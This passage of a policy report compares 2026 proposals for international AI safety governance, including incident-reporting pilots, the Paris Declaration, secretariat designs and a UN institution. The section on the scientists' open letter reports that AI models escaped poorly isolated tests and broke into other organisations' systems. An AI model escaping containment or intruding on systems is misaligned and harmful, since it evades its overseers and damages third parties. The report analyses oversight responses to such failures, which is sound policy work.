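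The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* recommends a dedicated transatlantic forum where governments and regulators could discuss tensions over frontier AI. It bases this recommendation on the American government's suspension of two Anthropic models in June. The forum deals with jurisdictional conflict more directly than the other looser proposals, since it could bring together the officials who control access and those who want it. However, it would presumably leave out Australia, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea.

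### Many institutes with common standards

Komaitis proposed building more capacity in individual countries and connecting it. He supported the September call by Finland and Norway for testing, common standards and incident reporting, but thought its proposal for a new institution needed further consideration. He pointed out that no single organisation runs the whole Internet. One develops technical standards, regional registries coordinate the numbers that identify networks, and another body coordinates other critical identifiers.

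The AI equivalent would have four parts: common standards for evaluation, security and reporting; trusted ways to share sensitive information; accreditation for institutes that can handle frontier systems safely; and controlled access to models. An evaluation in London should be comparable with one in Nairobi. Researchers in Nairobi may also spot risks in local languages or public services that testers in California would miss.

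This plan would do more than most proposals to reduce uneven participation, but it would need many more skilled testers, who are already scarce. IAPS warned that countries might waste resources if each created an institute just to join the Network, and suggested that regional institutes could represent several countries. Komaitis would probably accept this, since he allows for regional centres and doesn't expect every country to have a laboratory for frontier models. More institutes could also mean more overlapping work unless they actually adopted the common standards.

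The Internet comparison is weakest on access. Komaitis acknowledges that AI is much more concentrated than the Internet. A team defending a computer network can investigate an attack on its own machines, but an institute can't examine an unreleased model without permission. Accreditation might persuade a developer that an institute is competent, but it would not oblige the developer or its home government to grant access, so jurisdictional conflicts would remain.

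### Singapore's incident-reporting pilot

Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed a smaller first step, an AI incident reporting pilot, at an online meeting with leaders from 22 countries and the European Commission on 28 October 2026. According to The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes AI incident reporting pilot to boost AI safety*, interested countries would agree on categories of incidents and what information to share, then work out how to collect and exchange it securely. They would consider a wider framework only after learning what worked.

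Wong pointed out that most information about the safety of frontier models comes from their developers, although governments and businesses that use the models also see them fail. He wanted to learn from near misses too, which cause no harm and may not have to be reported under existing rules. Airlines and aviation authorities already study near misses.

Pooling reports helps most with rare failures. Suppose that a certain kind of failure happens at random, on average once every five years in each of ten countries. If a group expects μ such failures a year, its chance of seeing at least two is

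1 − e^(−μ)(1 + μ).

A country that expects an average of 0.2 reports has a 1.8% chance of receiving at least two. Ten such countries that share reports expect an average of two and have a 59% chance, so they are much more likely to notice a pattern. But if officials file the shared reports at random under five different labels, the chance that at least one label receives two or more falls to 27%. Wong's plan to begin with common categories therefore makes sense.

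Gill's objection to ad hoc arrangements applies to a voluntary pilot, which may miss the countries and companies with the most to report. Wong answered that a small trial would build confidence for a wider framework. His government seems to want one, since its foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, had proposed a UN convention on AI safety in September.

The pilot would be cheap and would give participating countries more equal access to warnings. It could also save several institutes from investigating the same kind of failure separately. But it would not settle who may test a model. Unless developers had a duty to report incidents, it also would not have shortened the weeks between OpenAI learning of the intrusion into the Australian health portal and the Australian government learning of it. The American government could join without accepting a new institution, though it has given no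 public sign that it will.

### The Paris Declaration

Nine governments and nine companies signed a broader set of promises on 9 November 2026. The text, in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), contains three commitments:

- Governments, researchers and developers will establish a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. They will also publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format and create a public repository, which could hold test tools and results.
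- Developers will disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, support independent evaluation where appropriate, and build in ways to shut down models under their control. Governments recognise that the law should make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage, including across borders.
- All three groups will share information about serious incidents and develop early warning systems. Governments will also give whistleblowers confidential channels for raising concerns.

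The signatories recognise that existing networks can help make test methods and results more comparable and more accessible in different regions, but the Network is the only one they name. They do not give it a budget, a deadline or any staff. Only four of its ten members signed (Canada, France, Japan and the United Kingdom), so the signatories could not have given it orders. The other signatories were Bahrain, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone.

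The standard format and repository address duplicated work more directly than anything in the published bilateral agreements. The format could serve as the reporting template that the Network has not yet agreed on. But a repository of finished work would not stop two institutes from testing the same model in the same month, and the declaration does not mention sharing plans for future tests. Someone would also have to maintain the repository and check its contents.

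The declaration would do less about jurisdictional conflict. Developers agreed to support evaluators only "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". Under that wording, American officials could continue to see a model first.

The signatories left open whether to create a common body. On incident reporting, they saw value in "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help, and what its scope could be". Such a mechanism could be a permanent staff, a list of emergency contacts or an annual meeting. The text does not specify who would join or fund it, whether companies would take part or whether the Network could serve the same purpose. Supporters of a secretariat may see this as a first step, but governments also use such wording when they cannot agree.

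The signatories include Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI but not the United States, and the text gives no reason for the country's absence. The American government may have objected to the declaration, or the absence may reflect who attended or how the organisers ran the event.

### A secretariat inside the Network

The think tanks that wrote before the Network's first meeting in November 2024 asked for less than many politicians did two years later. CSIS wanted members to carry out a few projects well, beginning with a research agenda, and then agree on a common approach to testing. It did not recommend a secretariat. It suggested meeting about every six months, and the Network has since met more often than that without permanent staff.

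CSIS also proposed that the more mature institutes take on more of the work while others contribute in specialised ways. New members would have to demonstrate a minimum level of expertise, and countries that fell short could cooperate through organisations such as the OECD or the G20. This plan would limit overlap and keep the group small enough to act, but it would exclude countries that lack expertise from the group best placed to help them gain it. CSIS said that it did not want an elite club, but that members with little to contribute would make cooperation harder for everyone. It still valued the perspectives of some developing countries, which might reveal risks that existing members had missed.

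IAPS tried to reconcile a wide membership with an effective core by creating three classes of member.

| Class | Who would qualify | Rights |
|---|---|---|
| Core | Countries with an established institute or an equivalent body | Vote, lead working groups and use all shared resources |
| Associate | Countries whose government work on AI safety is just beginning | Join working groups and use some resources, but not vote |
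| Observer | Other countries, international organisations, universities and companies | Join particular projects and use selected resources |

The secretariat would organise meetings, help members share information and give other international bodies a single point of contact. The most developed institutes, which IAPS expected to be the British and American ones, would have permanent seats, and one to three other core members would join them in rotation. The two permanent members would hold between 40% and 67% of the seats. If all eight other founders were core members, each would serve one term in eight if there were one rotating seat, or three terms in eight if there were three.

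In late 2024, neither Australia nor Kenya had said clearly whether it would set up an institute, so both might have started as associates without a vote. IAPS proposed offsetting some of this inequality with a common fund that could pay for members unable to afford to take part. Contributions would be voluntary at first and might later follow a formula based on the size of each member's economy.

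These officials would still represent their own institutes, so the office would not be independent of them. IAPS preferred this because it thought the Network should remain a place for technical cooperation and that an office could start small and grow. The office would relieve the institutes that were informally maintaining the Network, and might reduce overlap by sharing information about planned work. But the smaller members would have little more reason to trust the office with sensitive findings than they already had to trust London or Washington.

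IAPS also advised against sharing unreleased models across the whole Network. Shared access would let more institutes run tests and save developers from dealing with each one separately, but it would also place secrets in countries with weaker cyber security. Developers might want to choose their own partners, particularly since the EU AI Office, unlike most other members, has legal powers over them. The Network also cannot put pressure on a company, as its home government can. This secretariat would therefore not have resolved disputes over access.

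The Future Society, the think tank behind *Safer together*, wanted a secretariat to do more than run meetings and working groups. Its staff would also standardise evaluations, coordinate joint research, manage the admission of members, raise money and represent the Network abroad. The think tank considered three possible hosts for the secretariat.

| Host | Main advantages | Main drawbacks |
|---|---|---|
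| Members in turn, as in the G7 | Shared work and influence, a variety of ideas | Changing priorities, lost experience at each handover |
| One country permanently | Stable staff, existing facilities and contacts | Host may dominate, which could put off other members |
| An international organisation such as the OECD or UN | Legal immunity, wide reach, contributions scaled to the size of each economy | Slow procedures, a broader agenda, harder cooperation with developers |

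The events of 2026 strengthen the case for an international host, because legal immunity could protect an office's records from an order like the American one in June. But immunity could not make a developer hand over a new model, and developers may be less willing to share models with a large international organisation.

The Future Society also saw a danger in removing overlap completely. Institutes that specialise and accept one another's results save money and compete less for scarce staff, but a country that leaves cyber security tests to a partner has nobody to run them if the partnership breaks down. The dispute over Mythos 5.1 makes that danger easier to imagine. A secretariat that assigns work should therefore leave at least two institutes able to do the most important tests.

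### Canada's technology stability board

Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney called for a separate global "technology stability" body in September 2026, as reported in CityNews' *As the debate over AI's safety rages on around the world* (2026). His AI minister, Evan Solomon, discussed the idea with G7 ministers on 22 September. The body would evaluate models before release to make sure they do what their makers intend, according to Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*.

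Carney and Solomon modeled their proposed board on the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the global financial system and makes recommendations, a much smaller job than testing AI models before release. If the new board hired its own testers, it would compete with the institutes for staff and might repeat their work. If it relied on the institutes' tests, it would need their results and the developers' permission. Relying on the institutes seems more practical and could reduce overlap if governments agreed to use the same evaluation.

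A board within the G7 would include the United States and the United Kingdom, but Australia, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea would have no automatic seat. It could help settle jurisdictional conflicts only if the American government accepted its evaluations. President Trump repeated his opposition to AI regulation in a speech at the United Nations on the day Solomon spoke to the other ministers.

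Any such body could also come to depend on the companies it evaluates. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, warned in September against letting "a few companies in Silicon Valley" set the standard and shut out competitors. He was objecting to a request by Anthropic's chief executive to loosen American competition law so that companies could work together on safety, but the concern also applies to Carney's board. IAPS had suggested limiting companies to observer status and inviting them only to groups that needed their expertise.

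Solomon said on 3 December that the board had become more urgent. Asked whether governments would definitely create it, he said only that Canada was working with its allies, according to Global News' *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board* (2026).

### The scientists' containment body

In October 2026, more than 400 scientists, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, proposed a body with a narrower task in *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community*. They wrote it after AI models had escaped from poorly isolated tests and broken into other organisations' systems. The letter called for developers and testers to disconnect models capable of cyber-attacks from the Internet by default.

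Many useful tasks need an Internet connection, so the scientists also asked for an international body to standardise safer ways to connect models. It would consult governments and experts in AI and cyber security. It would also record containment failures, in which a model escapes the environment meant to confine it. Organisations would have to report these failures to the body, which would eventually make them public. The letter does not specify a host, a budget or a deadline for reports.

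Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign the letter. According to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*, he has argued that the recent incidents mainly reflect engineering failures, not existential risks. The scientists largely anticipated this objection in their letter. They accept that better isolation and procedures could have prevented the incidents, and they ask for both stronger containment and more research on making models behave predictably. A record of failures would be useful even if LeCun is right, because engineers learn from one another's mistakes.

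The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, raised a different objection, telling Reuters that the AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems. The Act gives the AI Office real powers, but governments outside the EU may not learn what developers report to it. Toby Walsh, an Australian computer scientist who signed the letter, said that countries can cooperate on reporting without adopting the same regulatory system, according to Arab48's *علماء يقترحون رقابة دولية لتوثيق إخفاقات خروج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة* (2026).

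The public record would help countries with few contacts at AI companies, and a common set of containment standards could save institutes from writing several. The main difficulty is the duty to report incidents. An international body cannot impose it on a company unless governments pass laws or sign an agreement, and a security agency may want to keep secret an incident that the letter would make public.

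### An institution under the United Nations

Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, made the most centralised proposal on 21 September 2026, in *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They call on companies to accept mandatory testing before deployment, and on governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and give every region access to trusted evaluation. They also ask UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene governments when a model crosses a capability threshold.

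Støre compared this institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, the nuclear watchdog, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026) reports that Guterres supported the idea. However, the call is not binding, creates no agency and defines no thresholds, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes.

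The thresholds would be difficult to apply. Suppose ten institutes test a model independently, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly reporting that the model has crossed a threshold. If one report is enough to convene governments, the chance of a false alarm is 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰). If two reports are required, it falls to 9%. But only a few institutes receive models before release. If only the American and British institutes had tested a model, a rule requiring two reports would let either government prevent the meeting.

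An institution with real verification powers could reduce all three faults. It could run or approve a single set of tests, decide the order in which governments see a model, and share findings with countries that have no institute. But governments would have to give up some control over access, pay for a large technical staff, and trust the institution with secrets that could help build weapons or competing models. Without verification powers, it would mainly add another set of standards and meetings.

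Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a civil rights organisation in Berlin, objects that a worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate while companies carried on as before. In cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, he argues that governments could enforce European AI law and existing laws against hacking now, with prison sentences for executives or fines in the billions. Such enforcement would put pressure on developers sooner than a new institution would, but it would not help governments share tests or warn one another.

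In IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge*, a former OECD chief of staff answers worries about speed by pointing out that governments swiftly created the International Energy Agency after the oil shocks of the 1970s, and the Financial Action Task Force in 1989 to fight money laundering. Both times, they focused on one problem and on what the new body had to do. That supports a narrow body for incident reports better than one that would set standards, verify compliance and convene governments. The article also contains a warning about relying on support from powerful states, since the OECD's 2021 agreement on a minimum corporate tax unravelled after Trump withdrew the United States.

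### Which governments would join

The September call had 22 first signatories, from 20 countries and the European Commission. Leaders of 11 more countries had endorsed it by 28 October, but the Straits Times names only four of the 11, including France. The table compares Network members' support for the call and for the Paris Declaration.

| Member | September call | Paris Declaration |
|---|---|---|
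| Canada | Signed | Signed |
| France | Endorsed later | Signed |
| Australia, European Union, Kenya, Singapore | Signed | Not listed |
| Japan, United Kingdom | Not among the first signatories | Signed |
| South Korea, United States | Not among the first signatories | Not listed |

At least eight of the ten members have therefore backed closer cooperation by supporting one of these texts, but neither text commits a government to a secretariat.

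Neither the United States nor China, the two countries that dominate AI development, was among the first signatories of the September call, so neither has publicly backed the proposed UN institution. IAPS suggested admitting China to the Network as an associate or, if existing members did not want closer ties with its government, admitting Chinese researchers and institutions as observers. Either arrangement would allow technical exchanges but would not let Chinese officials see an American model before release.

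Companies cannot fully replace a missing government. Of the six companies CNA names as signatories of the White House's voluntary safety accord, Anthropic and OpenAI also signed the Paris Declaration, while Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI did not. Even a willing company may have to withhold a model if its government orders it to, as Anthropic did in June.

A body without the United States could still write standards, collect reports from victims of incidents and test models that anyone can download. The American government may also have its own reason to take part. CSIS argued in 2024 that the Network gave American officials direct contact with the EU AI Office, which was preparing rules that would fall mostly on American companies. That reason may be stronger now that the AI Office enforces those rules, but the United States can keep that contact by staying in the Network in its current form.
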